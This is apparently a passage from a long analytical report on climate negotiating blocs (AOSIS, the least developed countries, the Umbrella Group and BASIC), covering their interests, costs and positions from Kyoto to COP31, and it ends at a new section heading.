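In the 1990s, AOSIS asked for percentage cuts in emissions. By 2009, it was also asking governments to hold warming well below 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. Most large countries preferred a limit of 2°C. For atoll states, the extra half degree meant higher seas and the likely loss of most of the coral reefs that protect their shores. At the Copenhagen conference that year, Tuvalu proposed a new protocol that included the lower limit, but the conference did not adopt it.

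At Cancún in 2010, the parties settled on 2°C but agreed to consider strengthening the goal to 1.5°C. This small concession obliged them to review the science between 2013 and 2015. The experts in the review concluded that governments should not treat warming of up to 2°C as safe. The islands and the LDCs could now cite the convention's own process to support their demand.

They also needed larger allies. Before the Paris COP in 2015, the Marshall Islands brought together the High Ambition Coalition, an informal alliance of rich and poor countries. SPREP, the Pacific islands' environment programme, credits it with helping to secure the 1.5°C goal and a five-year cycle for updating national plans. The chair of the LDC Group sat on the panel in Paris at which the American climate envoy, Todd Stern, told journalists about the coalition. Under the final text, the parties aim to keep warming well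 below 2°C and pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

*A symbolic victory on 1.5 degrees for LDC Group in Paris* (Burley, 2015) is right to call the victory symbolic. Governments accepted a stricter goal, but the same agreement let each of them decide its own cuts. The concession required little of the big emitters in 2015, which may explain why they made it.

### Cuts first or money first

Both groups want lower emissions and more money, but they rank these goals differently. The LDCs' main achievements have been in adaptation, meaning measures to cope with a changing climate. A flood-prone country that cannot afford embankments needs help soon, whatever happens to emissions by 2050. After winning the programme for urgent needs in Marrakesh, the LDCs obtained a process for longer-term national adaptation plans in 2010, which other countries then took up.

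AOSIS focuses more on cutting emissions (mitigation) than on adaptation. Betzold and colleagues counted 176 written submissions that the group or its members had sent to the UNFCCC since 1995. Mitigation was the main topic of 17% of them and adaptation of 11%. The difference is modest, and the researchers note that it may only reflect how fiercely governments disputed mitigation. But adaptation money can help an atoll only to a limited extent, because its people have few places to retreat to.

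The two groups also differ in wealth. The LDCs are poor by definition, while AOSIS includes some poor countries, such as Haiti, alongside the Bahamas and Singapore, which is one of the richest countries in the world. This mix makes it harder for AOSIS to plead poverty, and its strongest common argument is physical danger. Countries that belong to both groups can use either argument.

### Has AOSIS held together?

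Betzold, Castro and Weiler examined whether AOSIS had fragmented as the agenda grew and new blocs appeared. They coded written submissions from 1995 to 2011, lists of delegates, and two years of statements in open sessions, and drew on interviews with negotiators. One measure was the share of references to a topic that came from AOSIS as a group rather than from single members or members writing with other countries.

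| Period | Mitigation references made by the group | Adaptation references made by the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 71% | 89% |
| 2001–2005 | 72% | 64% |
| 2006–2011 | 19% | 43% |

The group seems to have stayed largely united even as more members sent in their own views on mitigation. Only four did so between 2001 and 2005, compared with 23 in the next period, but most of the 23 repeated the group's position. AOSIS wanted developed countries to cut emissions by at least 40% by 2020, and members generally asked for the same, except for the Maldives, which wanted 45%.

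Part of the change may reflect larger delegations. AOSIS members sent 638 delegates to Copenhagen, almost ten times as many as to Berlin, and a country with sixteen delegates can write more papers than one with two. Tuvalu alone produced 21% of the mitigation references and 31% of the adaptation references in the last period. A Samoan delegate told the researchers that this suited the others, because people would listen more to Tuvalu than to Samoa.

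Forests divided the members of AOSIS. Papua New Guinea, Guyana and Suriname have large rainforests and could earn money if rich countries paid them to prevent deforestation. Papua New Guinea helped to put that idea on the agenda in 2005. It and several other members wanted to sell credits for this on carbon markets, where the buyers could count them towards their own targets. Tuvalu opposed this and asked for payments outside the market. In the open sessions between December 2007 and December 2009, AOSIS spoke as a group 76 times on mitigation but only once on deforestation, while Papua New Guinea spoke on deforestation 18 times, Tuvalu 16 and Guyana 15. The group never made a written submission on deforestation.

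Betzold and colleagues conclude that AOSIS remained a close alliance despite these tensions, and the evidence on emission targets supports them. Their data end in 2011 and cover only public statements, so private disagreements would not show up. The pattern fits the cost explanation rather well, since the islands agreed easily on cuts that other countries would make but split over a scheme that promised money to some of them and meant weaker emission cuts for all.

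### Baku, The Hague and Antalya

At COP29 in Baku in November 2024, governments negotiated a new goal for climate finance. The least developed countries (LDCs) wanted at least $220 billion a year for themselves, and the small islands wanted $39 billion, according to Rediff's *COP29 Stalemate*. That is about $200 a year for each person in the LDCs and more than $450 for each islander. On Saturday 23 November, when the conference was already in overtime, the Azerbaijani presidency handed out a draft with a total of $300 billion a year by 2035, and both groups walked out of the meeting. Climate Home News' *COP29 Bulletin Day 12* reported that the LDC chair, Evans Njewa of Malawi, objected to the amount and to the lack of guaranteed minimum shares. LDC negotiators also complained that nobody had consulted them on the draft.

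The minimum shares would have come to $259 billion of the proposed $300 billion, leaving $41 billion for all other developing countries combined. They would have taken only about a quarter of a $1 trillion package, which is roughly the annual need that the Union of Concerned Scientists (2024) cited from several studies. The two groups' demand was therefore a greater threat to the rest of the G77 when the total was smaller.

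AOSIS (2024) said the same evening that it had left only the stalled finance discussions and remained committed to the process. It joined the consensus in its *COP29 Closing Plenary* statement (2024), and the final figure was still $300 billion. The two groups could have tried to block the deal under the consensus rule. But everyone at the talks knew that countries that depend on the money lose more from a failed conference than the donors do.

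The islands have had more success in court, where no consensus rule applies. Vanuatu led a campaign, started by Pacific law students, for an opinion from the International Court of Justice. The UN General Assembly requested the opinion in March 2023, and the judges delivered it unanimously on 23 July 2025. They held that all states, including those outside the climate treaties, have a legal duty to prevent significant harm to the climate. They treated 1.5°C as the Paris Agreement's primary temperature goal and held that governments' national plans must be capable of contributing adequately to it. A state that breaches its duties may owe compensation if the injured country can prove a sufficiently direct link between the breach and the damage.

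The advisory opinion is not binding, and the link between emissions and damage will be hard to prove. But the judges granted Vanuatu part of what rich countries had refused it in 1991, and they gave the 1.5°C goal some legal weight.

The opinion did not lead to agreement at COP31 in Antalya in November 2026. EcoPortal's *Los estados insulares dan por insuficiente el texto de la COP31* (2026) reports that AOSIS thought the text was not enough to secure its members' survival. Eco-Business' *COP31 falls short, and not just on fossil fuels* reports that about 90 countries, including the LDC bloc, rejected the proposed pact. Chatterjee and Kung, however, describe many developing countries and their groups as willing to adopt it despite its weak provisions on finance. These two accounts are hard to reconcile fully, but both blocs were split over the fossil fuel roadmap, so some members may not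 have shared their bloc's official position.

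## What did the members of the Umbrella Group have in common?

The members of the Umbrella Group wanted as much freedom as possible in how they met their emission targets, but they faced very different costs. Some expected cuts to be very expensive, while Russia, a member for many years, could meet its first target without cutting anything.

### From JUSCANZ to the Umbrella Group

The EU's members negotiate together, so other industrialised countries that disagreed with the EU faced a large bloc. In the early 1990s, Japan, the United States, Canada, Australia, Norway and New Zealand began to coordinate their positions, according to the encyclopedia article *Umbrella Group*. Diplomats called them JUSCANZ or JUSCANNZ after their initials, and later JUSSCANNZ, with a second S for Switzerland. By 2000, Switzerland had moved to the new Environmental Integrity Group.

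The name "Umbrella Group" caught on after the Kyoto conference of 1997, and Russia and Ukraine joined the original six. Iceland, Israel and Kazakhstan also became members. Britain joined in 2023, three years after leaving the EU. Brexit hardly changed the cost of closing a British power station, so Britain's move suggests that membership depends a good deal on which other groups are open to a country.

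Babiker, Jacoby and colleagues called the group a "loose coalition" in *The Evolution of a Climate Regime* (2002), and countries have stayed in it despite serious quarrels with other members. Russia and Ukraine were both still members in 2015, a year after Russia annexed Crimea. In *Bloc party*, a guide to the blocs from that year, Pashley advised readers not to bring the subject up. Russia is no longer a member.

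### Trading, forests and developing countries

Around the time of Kyoto, the group wanted countries to be free to meet their targets by paying for cuts abroad through emissions trading. American enthusiasm for trading came partly from a defeat in Congress, according to *Three Ways to Understand State Actors in International Negotiations* (Downie 2013), which drew on interviews with officials who had worked on the talks. In 1993, the Clinton administration planned to reduce emissions mainly through an energy tax, which Congress quickly rejected. That left trading as the only market-based policy, and officials already knew it from the Clean Air Act. Senior staff at the Department of Energy would consider targets only if trading came with them. One official told Downie, "The tougher the targets the greater flexibility should be."

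The group also wanted credit for forests and farm soils, which absorb carbon dioxide. The protocol allowed some credit, but its article on existing forests was so vague that each side could interpret it as it liked. Generous credits would let a country with large forests meet part of its target without changing anything.

The United States in particular also wanted commitments from large developing countries. In July 1997, the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution against signing any protocol that lacked them. President Clinton called for "meaningful participation" by developing countries that October, and the G77 then distanced itself from anything that resembled a new commitment, according to *Introduction and Overview* (Weyant and Hill, 1999).

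One reason for this demand was fear of competition from countries without targets. Another was that emissions cuts were cheaper in developing countries, so trading with them would save money. *International Emissions Quota Trading Regimes*, from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), cites a study that put the total cost of Kyoto for Canada and the United States at $720 billion without trading, $670 billion if the two traded with each other, and $340 billion if India joined them. Unrestricted trading with developing countries would probably have required them to accept some limit on their emissions, since otherwise nobody could tell how much they had to sell.

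### Were cuts more expensive outside Europe?

If cost explains the group, its members should have faced higher costs than the EU, but this is hard to see from their Kyoto targets alone. The EU had to cut its emissions by 8% from 1990 levels, the United States by 7%, and Japan and Canada by 6%. New Zealand, Russia and Ukraine only had to stay at their 1990 levels, while Norway could emit 1% more, Australia 8% and Iceland 10%.

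But American emissions were growing faster than European ones. Most models projected that they would be about 30% above the 1990 level by 2010, so the American target meant a cut of about 28% from expected emissions. European emissions were expected to grow by about 14%, so the EU's target meant a cut of 19%.

Weyant and Hill compared the results of thirteen economic models. The IPCC later tabulated these results with those of a few other models. The table below gives the median across the models that covered all four regions, with ten models for marginal cost and six for GDP. Marginal cost is the cost of the last tonne of carbon a region must cut to meet its target, here in 1990 dollars.

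| | United States | Western Europe | Japan | Canada, Australia and New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal cost without trading | $171 | $208 | $304 | $179 |
| Lowest and highest estimates | $76–322 | $20–665 | $97–645 | $46–425 |
| Marginal cost with trading among Annex I countries | $71 | $71 | $71 | $71 |
| GDP loss in 2010 without trading | 1.00% | 0.79% | 0.75% | 1.83% |
| GDP loss in 2010 with trading among Annex I countries | 0.49% | 0.23% | 0.21% | 0.63% |

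The ranges overlap almost completely, so they don't distinguish the group from the EU. Comparing regions within each model is more useful, because a model that gives a high cost for one region tends to give high costs for all of them. Nine of the twelve models that covered both Japan and Europe put the marginal cost higher in Japan, but seven of eleven put the American cost below the European one. Europe's cost therefore falls between those of two Umbrella Group members.

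Ranking the regions by lost GDP gives a different order. All six models show larger losses in Canada, Australia and New Zealand than in Europe, and five of seven show larger losses in the United States, but Japan usually loses less than Europe. Japan already used energy efficiently, so cutting each further tonne of emissions was expensive, but it had few tonnes to cut for the size of its economy. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta define cost as a share of national income, so GDP loss is the fairer test of their theory. It supports the theory for most of the original members, though not for Japan. The models did not report Norway separately.

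Costs also differed greatly inside the EU, even though its members negotiated together. According to one set of estimates, the marginal cost would have ranged from $91 in Britain to $385 in Denmark if each member had met its share of the target alone.

These estimates are weak evidence of why the group formed, because they depend on targets that governments had only just negotiated. Australia's costs would have been higher if it had not won the right to increase its emissions. The estimates are better evidence about the next dispute, which was over the rules for meeting the targets.

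The cost explanation also fits the positions on trading poorly. According to the medians in the table, trading would have saved Europe about 0.56% of GDP, slightly more than it would have saved the United States or Japan. Europe had as good a financial reason as they did to want unrestricted trading, yet the EU wanted to limit it.

### Russia's surplus

Russia's economy shrank sharply in the 1990s, and its emissions fell too. Its target was set at its 1990 emissions level, so it could expect to have permits left over to sell. Critics called this surplus "hot air" because a country could buy it instead of cutting emissions at home, without anyone making a new cut elsewhere. Ukraine was in a similar position.

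Russia and Japan were therefore at opposite ends of the cost scale. Russia hoped to sell permits and Japan expected to buy them. A limit on trading would have hurt both, so they wanted the same rule. The theory of costs and exposure groups similar countries, so it is not designed to find alliances between buyers and sellers.

Europeans could have bought the surplus as well, which would have raised its price for everyone else. Weyant and Hill describe a scenario with one emissions market for the EU and another for the remaining Annex I countries. Separating the markets made Kyoto more expensive for the EU, because Russia and the United States had cheaper cuts to offer. The protocol did let EU members meet their targets jointly and divide the cuts among themselves. But the prevailing view in Europe was that countries should make most of their cuts at home.

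### The breakdown at The Hague

Governments tried to settle the rules at COP6 in The Hague in November 2000. They began with about 250 pages of text in square brackets, which mark wording the parties have not agreed on. Officials were supposed to clear up the text in the first week and leave the main political choices to ministers in the second. But the officials had no authority to make concessions, so the ministers arrived to find technical disputes they were poorly equipped to resolve.

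Jan Pronk, the Dutch environment minister who presided over the conference, put forward a short compromise. More than 150 parties were present, but in the last 36 hours the talks came down to a dispute between the EU and the United States, which had the Umbrella Group's support. The two sides could not agree on two questions left over from Kyoto: how much of its target a country could meet through trading, and how much credit it should get for forests and soils. The parties suspended the conference to avoid declaring it a failure, and a follow-up meeting in Ottawa soon broke down too.

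In March 2001, George W. Bush's new administration rejected the protocol as fatally flawed. In July, the remaining countries reached a political agreement in Bonn that gave the rest of the Umbrella Group much of what the EU had refused at The Hague. The EU dropped its demand for limits on trading. Canada, Japan and Russia received forest credits worth 54 million tonnes of carbon a year, and Russia won another 15.4 million in Marrakech that November.

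The protocol's rule for taking effect explains this. The countries ratifying it had to account for at least 55% of Annex I carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Without the United States, which accounted for 36%, 64% remained, only nine points more than necessary, so either Japan or Russia could keep the protocol from taking effect by staying out. According to Babiker and colleagues, negotiators also found it easier to accept these provisions once the United States was no longer the main beneficiary. The concessions reduced the protocol's environmental benefit, and IPPR, a British think tank, complained that pressure from the Umbrella Group had weakened it.

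### How the members parted

The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, and Australia ratified it only in 2007. Canada ratified it but let its emissions rise far above its target. In 2011, Canada refused to comply, according to Climate Policy Info Hub, and announced that it would withdraw, which spared it from buying permits to cover the gap. The models had predicted comparatively large GDP losses for all three countries. Cost may therefore explain which members abandoned Kyoto better than it explains why they had formed a group. However, New Zealand, which the models grouped with Canada and Australia, ratified the protocol and stayed in.

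Norway's first target had allowed a 1% increase in emissions, but for 2013 to 2020 it accepted a cut of 16% from 1990 levels. Japan, New Zealand and Russia took no target for that period. Norway exports oil and gas and already got nearly all its electricity from hydropower, so it had few cheap cuts left to make at home. But it had the money to buy permits through emissions trading, which let it promise a larger cut than it would have to make itself.

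By 2018, the members differed openly over the Paris Agreement too. Climate Action Network's *Who will hold the leadership Umbrella for the Group?* (2018), a campaigners' newsletter, remarked that the group's members did not have much in common. Australia, Canada, Japan and Russia had just reaffirmed their support for the agreement at a G20 summit, where the United States asked for its own paragraph.

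The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined under President Biden in 2021, and gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave again. Its costs of cutting emissions cannot have changed enough between elections to explain these reversals.

### The group without the United States

On 7 January 2026, about three weeks before the second US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect, the White House announced that the United States would also leave the UNFCCC and 65 other international bodies, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* (2026). No other country has announced that it would leave the convention. To leave, a party must notify the UN in writing and then wait a year. The United Nations' official notice, *United States of America* (2026), records that the United States gave notification on 27 February 2026 and that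 its withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027.

In December 2026, the United States is still legally a party. It has stopped paying its contribution to the secretariat, usually about 22% of the core budget, and failed to report its emissions in 2025. It has also stayed away from the yearly conference two years in a row (Gelles and Friedman, 2026, *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks*).

American lawyers disagree about whether a president can take the country out of the convention alone. The Senate approved the convention by 92–0 in 1992, but the constitution does not say whether leaving also requires the Senate's consent. In 1979, the Supreme Court declined to decide a similar case. Sue Biniaz, a former American climate negotiator, told Carbon Brief that the mainstream legal view is that a president can withdraw alone. She also finds it persuasive that a later president could rejoin based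 on the 1992 vote. Depledge thinks that the Senate would have to vote again, and that the country therefore could not rejoin.

The remaining members still speak as a group, and their recent positions seem closer to the EU's. At COP30 in Brazil, they called for the gap in national plans to be addressed in a way that would keep 1.5°C within reach, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 11 November 2025* (2025). A year later in Antalya, governments had to decide whether to continue a work programme on cutting emissions. Chatterjee (2026), in *Failure to agree on continuation of Mitigation Work Programme*, reports that the Umbrella Group, the EU and AOSIS all wanted to link the programme closely to the five-yearly review of progress under the Paris Agreement. The Arab Group and Russia, a former Umbrella Group member, rejected the text, and the parties postponed the decision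 to their next session.

However, the group split over the "Antalya pact". Australia had helped to propose it, but Carbon Brief names Britain among those that rejected it. Goodfellow (2026), in *The COP We Need #6*, a personal blog, also lists Norway among the objectors.

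## Why did Brazil, South Africa, India and China form BASIC?

The Kyoto Protocol set no emission targets for developing countries, and the Umbrella Group wanted the next agreement to end that exemption for the largest of them. Brazil, South Africa, India and China formed BASIC in November 2009, nine days before the Copenhagen conference opened, mainly to defend the exemption. They agreed on what to refuse but had much less in common in income, energy supply and forests. Some of them seem to have joined for reasons largely unrelated to the cost of cutting emissions.

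### Pressure in smaller rooms

Rich countries began to single out the four in 2005, when the G8, a club of leading industrial powers, invited them and Mexico to a joint meeting that diplomats called the G8+5. Invitations to discuss climate change in the G20 and the 17-member Major Economies Forum followed, according to Hochstetler in *The G-77, BASIC, and global climate governance*. In the UN talks, the four could shelter among the other members of the G77. The smaller meetings gave them more influence over the outcome but also put much more pressure on them to act.

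In 2009, the members of the Major Economies Forum, including Brazil, South Africa, India and China, accepted the goal of keeping warming to 2°C. But *China, India, block international 2050 emission targets* (Physics Today, July 2009) reported that when officials tried to add a target of halving global emissions by 2050, China and India opposed any mention of it and the negotiations broke down.

India's environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, explained to parliament that December why his government accepted a temperature limit but not a global emissions target. He said an emissions target would result in a binding commitment for developing countries. Suppose that rich and developing countries each emit 50 units a year, and the target is to halve the total to 50. If rich countries cut their emissions by 80%, they still emit 10 units, which leaves 40 for developing countries. Developing countries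 must then emit a fifth less than they do now, even though no treaty has set them a target. A temperature limit doesn't determine so clearly how much each group must cut.

### From New Delhi to Beijing

India and China moved first, signing an *Agreement on Cooperation on Addressing Climate Change* in New Delhi on 21 October 2009. It set up a working group to meet every year, alternating between the two countries, and exchange views on the international negotiations and domestic policy. Both governments called the UNFCCC and the Kyoto Protocol the most appropriate framework for dealing with climate change. This defended the two lists of countries, since Kyoto bound only one of them. The agreement ran for five years and would renew automatically once unless either side objected.

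India had also been considering a different course. Eight days earlier, Ramesh had written a letter, later leaked, proposing that India prioritize its membership of the G20 and the Major Economies Forum over its membership of the G77, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The Great Betrayal at Copenhagen, India caves in to a bad deal* (2010). The letter also offered more open reporting of India's domestic actions, but without international monitoring.

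China then invited Brazil and South Africa to a meeting in Beijing on 27 and 28 November, and Sudan to represent the G77. Global Dashboard's *A Guide to the BASIC Coalition* (2010) concludes that China instigated BASIC's formation. China brought a ten-page negotiating strategy to the meeting, according to Smart Climate Policy (2009), a blog that relayed Indian press reports.

The ministers were also in a hurry because Denmark, the host of the Copenhagen conference, was preparing its own draft agreement, and the four countries wanted a rival text. Dialogue Earth's *The BASIC ‘Copenhagen Accord’ revealed* describes their draft. It proposed a second round of Kyoto targets from 2013 to 2020, which would also bind the United States. Developing countries would take "autonomous" action at home, without international monitoring. Rich countries could not tax imports for the carbon emitted in making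 them. A global fund would pay for emission cuts, adaptation and technology. One critic found the draft very weak on finance, particularly for the least developed countries.

Ramesh would not accept binding emission cuts for India, a fixed year for its emissions to peak, or international monitoring of actions that India paid for itself. After the Beijing meeting, he announced that the four would leave Copenhagen together if the other side violated their non-negotiable terms. "Our entry and exit will be collective," he told reporters. The threat made it harder for any member to settle separately, because doing so would break a public promise.

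They had some reason to want such a promise. In late November, China had announced its emissions pledge without waiting for India, and an Indian analyst quoted by Global Issues saw an element of betrayal in this. In Copenhagen, BASIC's ministers consulted each other almost every hour, and the Indian and Chinese delegations met up to six times a day.

### Why a cap frightened all four

The four countries shared an interest in economic growth. *Comparing Climate Commitments* (McKibbin, Morris and Wilcoxen, 2010) used a model of the world economy to project carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels. Its projections imply that, without climate policy, China's emissions in 2020 would have been about 3.2 times as high as in 2005, India's 2.2 times and Brazil's 1.6 times, compared with only about 1.24 times for the United States.

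Capping each country's emissions at their 2005 level would therefore have demanded much larger percentage cuts from countries that were still industrialising. China would have had to emit 68% less in 2020 than it otherwise would have, India 54% less and Brazil 38% less, but the United States only 19% less. The model does not cover South Africa separately.

Nobody knew how fast these economies would grow, so a cap that looked generous in 2009 could have become very tight by 2020. China and India therefore preferred to promise lower emissions per unit of GDP, because that limit, unlike a cap, moves with growth. In the model, China's economy roughly quadruples between 2005 and 2020, so if China emits 40% less per unit of GDP, its emissions still rise to about 2.5 times the 2005 level. Had its economy only tripled, the same promise would have allowed 1.8 times.

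### Four unlike economies

Only China and India were growing very fast. Hochstetler puts Brazil and South Africa closer to the world average. The table combines Hochstetler's income comparison with 2005 emissions figures from McKibbin and colleagues. The entries on South Africa's emissions come from Global Dashboard.

| | Brazil | South Africa | India | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income per head, compared with Brazil | – | About the same | One third | Two thirds |
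| Fossil carbon dioxide per head | 2 tonnes | Far above China's | 1 tonne | 4 tonnes |
| Fossil carbon dioxide per $1,000 of GDP | 0.40 tonnes | Similar to China's | 1.40 tonnes | 2.35 tonnes |
| Main source of electricity | Hydropower | Coal | Coal | Coal |

Chevallier (2011) describes cutting emissions as a challenge that emerging southern economies share because they depend mostly on cheap coal. That fits South Africa, India and China, but Brazil got most of its electricity from dams and could cut emissions most by stopping deforestation in the Amazon. Brazil's figure of 2 tonnes leaves out deforestation, which is probably why Hochstetler ranks its emissions per head above China's and India's.

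Brazil might also have earned money from a strict agreement, because rich countries were discussing payments for forests left standing. South Africa would have had to replace the coal plants that powered its mines and factories, yet since the mid-2000s it had been more willing than most of its partners to consider binding commitments.

### What they pledged and what it would cost

By 31 January 2010, all four had sent the UNFCCC their plans for 2020, largely based on what they had announced in 2009. McKibbin and colleagues estimated what would happen if every country with an economy-wide target met it by putting a price on carbon at home. The last two columns compare 2020 with those targets met to 2020 with no climate policy.

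| | Pledge for 2020 | Emissions | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 40–45% less carbon dioxide per unit of GDP than in 2005 | -22% | -3.7% |
| India | 20–25% less emissions per unit of GDP than in 2005 | +0.4% | +0.7% |
| Brazil | 36–39% below projected emissions | +0.6% (pledge not modelled) | -0.4% |
| South Africa | 34% below projected emissions | No separate estimate | No separate estimate |

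China's pledge was serious on these figures. It would have lost a larger share of GDP than the United States (2.7%), though less than Western Europe (4.9%). India promised almost nothing beyond what it would have done anyway, and it would have gained slightly because other countries' cuts raised the prices of its exports relative to its imports. In 2020, a tonne of carbon dioxide would have cost about $21 in China and $1.40 in India.

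The GDP figures include the effects of other countries' cuts, so they don't isolate the cost of each country's own promise. Brazil loses a little GDP in the model even though the researchers gave it no emissions target. They gave it none because it had committed itself to a list of actions, such as reducing deforestation and using more alternative energy, and not to the level of emissions it expected to result. They also counted only emissions from fossil fuels, so they would have missed most of what Brazil was offering. South Africa has no separate figure because the model groups it with other developing countries.

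South Africa's offer was in some ways the boldest. The country also offered to cut emissions to 42% below projections by 2025, and said they would peak between 2020 and 2025, stay level for about a decade and then fall. All this depended on foreign money and expertise, but South Africa had still named a period for its peak. India had refused to negotiate one for itself, and China was equally unwilling to discuss one.

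The pledges therefore give little sign that the four countries shared a burden. But the pledges were voluntary, and each government had chosen one it could accept. The four had united over the cost of an emissions cap, which they avoided.

### Four motives for one position

In 2010, after a workshop in Shanghai with participants from all four countries, the American energy analyst Michael Levi tried to work out what each country got from BASIC. In *Explaining the BASIC Coalition*, he found China's membership the easiest to explain, since China would have taken the same positions alone and the group gave it the support of three other large countries.

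Levi found the other three countries' reasons for joining harder to explain. India had no inherent need to resist international checks on its emissions, but it feared that China would make a separate deal with the United States at India's expense, and BASIC let it keep watch on China. Brazil wanted to be seen as a defender of Africa, partly because it hoped for a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. It argued that blurring the line between rich and poor countries at all would eventually create new duties for the poorest. South Africa gained a place among the leading negotiators, and then had to argue for China's position.

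Some of this fits the events of 2009 well. The four dropped a deadline for making the Copenhagen agreement legally binding when their leaders met President Obama on the last day, and Global Dashboard reports that Brazil and South Africa appear to have been unhappy about it. South Africa later stressed that it had also negotiated as part of a broader group that wanted a deal, which suggests that its interests differed from China's.

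Levi's account of India is less convincing. Ramesh told parliament that developing countries, "particularly India", had kept a global emissions target out of the agreement, and he counted the absence of a peak year as a success. India was the poorest of the four and emitted the least per head, so it had the strongest case for more room to grow. The evidence on monitoring is mixed, because it was one of Ramesh's red lines, but India also claimed to have pushed China into accepting a limited form of it. India may well have acted both from a dislike of caps and from fear of what China might do without it.

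Researchers at the Stockholm Environment Institute took a position between these two views. *Together Alone* (Hallding, Olsson and colleagues, 2011) argues that domestic priorities limit how far the four countries can work together, but that each also sees geopolitical value in cooperating. An earlier brief, *Together Alone?* (Olsson, Atteridge and colleagues, 2010), described them as partners who also competed for markets and status, and who used BASIC partly to keep an eye on one another.

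The cost of an emissions cap explains what BASIC demanded better than it explains who joined. Many developing countries with growing emissions had reason to fear a cap. Mexico had faced the same pressure as the four members in the G8+5, but it had left the G77 when it joined the OECD, and it did not join BASIC. The four that did join were all large regional powers that still counted as developing countries, and each wanted more influence than the G77 alone could give it.

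### What BASIC did to the G77

The Heinrich Böll Foundation's article accused BASIC of having "brazenly deserted" the G77 in Copenhagen. The ministers tried to repair the damage by inviting Yemen, which then chaired the G77, to their January 2010 meeting in New Delhi. South Africa's minister promised that BASIC would make no decisions outside the G77, according to Global Issues. At the Durban conference in 2011, Brazil's chief negotiator even denied that BASIC was a negotiating group.

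BASIC and the rest of the G77 both had good reasons to stay together. The G77 carries more weight with China and India in it, and the four look less like a group of big emitters when they speak for the developing world. Hochstetler also finds that the two groups mostly agreed on funding. BASIC repeatedly pressed rich countries to deliver the funds they had promised in Copenhagen, and after 2010 it stressed that small islands, the least developed countries and Africa should have priority for adaptation money.

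But the G77 lost prominence. Hochstetler cites surveys that asked participants at the climate conferences whom they saw as leaders. The share naming the G77 fell from 27% in 2008 to 19% in 2010. Over the same period, China's share stayed between 47 and 52%, the American share rose from 27 to 50%, and the EU's fell from 62 to 45%. BASIC probably contributed to the G77's decline, since four G77 members had negotiated with an American president in front of the world's press. The surveys can't prove this, because the change of government in Washington also altered whom people regarded as leaders.

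Under Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism, rich countries could meet part of their targets by paying for projects that cut emissions in developing countries. Of the projects that had earned credits by 2012, 52% were in China, 21.5% in India, nearly 8% in Brazil and 0.5% in South Africa, which left less than a fifth for all other developing countries. China, India and Brazil were also the main recipients of licences for clean energy technology. Investors preferred countries with good infrastructure and skilled workers, so this could have happened without bad faith on BASIC's part. But a Malawian negotiator who helped to win such a scheme could expect most of the money to go elsewhere.

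BASIC offered some compensation. In New Delhi, Brazil's minister announced that the four would create a fund for small islands and the least developed countries, and decide on contributions at the next meeting. Two years later, Hochstetler found that the case for more aid from BASIC to the rest of the G77 was still mostly rhetorical. India, Brazil and South Africa ran a joint fund of about $3 million a year for small projects in poor countries, but had not spent it on climate.

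Hochstetler also noted that the four had disagreed seriously in Durban over what they should do themselves, and thought BASIC was unlikely to keep its central role. BASIC still exists, but it has never again been as important as it was in Copenhagen.

### Border charges and fossil fuels

BASIC's ministers met every quarter in the early years, but they now seem to meet about once a year. Much of what unites them now is opposition to European trade policy. At the opening of COP30 in Belém in November 2025, India spoke for BASIC and for the larger Like-Minded Developing Countries. It warned that unilateral climate-related trade measures could become instruments of protectionism, according to the High Commission of India, Pretoria's *India Reaffirms Commitment to Equity, Climate Justice and Multilateralism at CoP30* (2025).

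The main target is the EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism, or CBAM. Since 1 January 2026, EU firms that import iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen or electricity have owed a carbon price on them, according to Balkan Green Energy News. Down To Earth's *EU rejects claims CBAM is unilateral* reports that the EU's climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, denied in Belém that CBAM was a unilateral trade measure and defended it as a way to prevent leakage, in which carbon-heavy production moves to countries with laxer rules.

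The charge partly undoes what BASIC won in 2009. A steelmaker that relies on coal now faces a carbon cost on its sales to Europe even if its government never agreed to a cap. The four can help block a text at a COP because decisions there require consensus, but they have no such power over European import law. They had anticipated the problem, since their Beijing draft ruled out border taxes on carbon.

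The four countries have also objected to carbon border charges through BRICS, a broader group of emerging powers to which they all belong. In August 2026, BRICS environment ministers called such charges "punitive, discriminatory and protectionist", as The Wire's *BRICS Members Oppose EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, Call It Discriminatory* reports. Just before COP31, Euronews' *Europe's climate tax risks opening a new trade war with India* (2026) described the EU's charge as a likely subject of dispute at the conference.

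BASIC's ministers met again in Antalya on 17 November 2026, chaired by South Africa. *India, BASIC nations reaffirm commitment to equitable climate action at COP31* (Gulati, 2026) reports that they agreed to keep coordinating at technical and ministerial level. Their joint position had changed little since 2009. In the South African Government's *Forestry, Fisheries and the Environment on BASIC Ministerial Meeting on Climate Change* (2026), they blamed rising temperatures on developed countries' lack of ambition and inadequate support for other countries. They wanted developed countries to reach net zero emissions well before 2050.

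They were much less united on fossil fuels. As president of COP30, Brazil had produced a roadmap for moving away from them. Earlier in November, India had rejected a COP31 pledge on electrification, citing economic concerns, according to *COP30 fossil fuel roadmap calls for national transition plans* (Das, 2026). In Antalya, the four ministers "warmly welcomed" the main decision from Belém but only "noted" Brazil's presentation of its roadmap, which is about the weakest polite response in the language of the climate talks.

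## What happened when the blocs met at Copenhagen, and how was the deadlock loosened?

The Copenhagen conference of December 2009 had to settle what would follow the Kyoto Protocol's first round of targets, which ran out in 2012. About 115 world leaders attended and produced a short political text, the Copenhagen Accord, but the conference did not adopt it. In *Inside Copenhagen*, Dimitrov (2010), a government delegate, called the failure worse than the delegates' worst-case scenario. Yet the Paris Agreement of 2015 rests on the Accord's main idea, that every country chooses its own pledge.

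### One treaty or two

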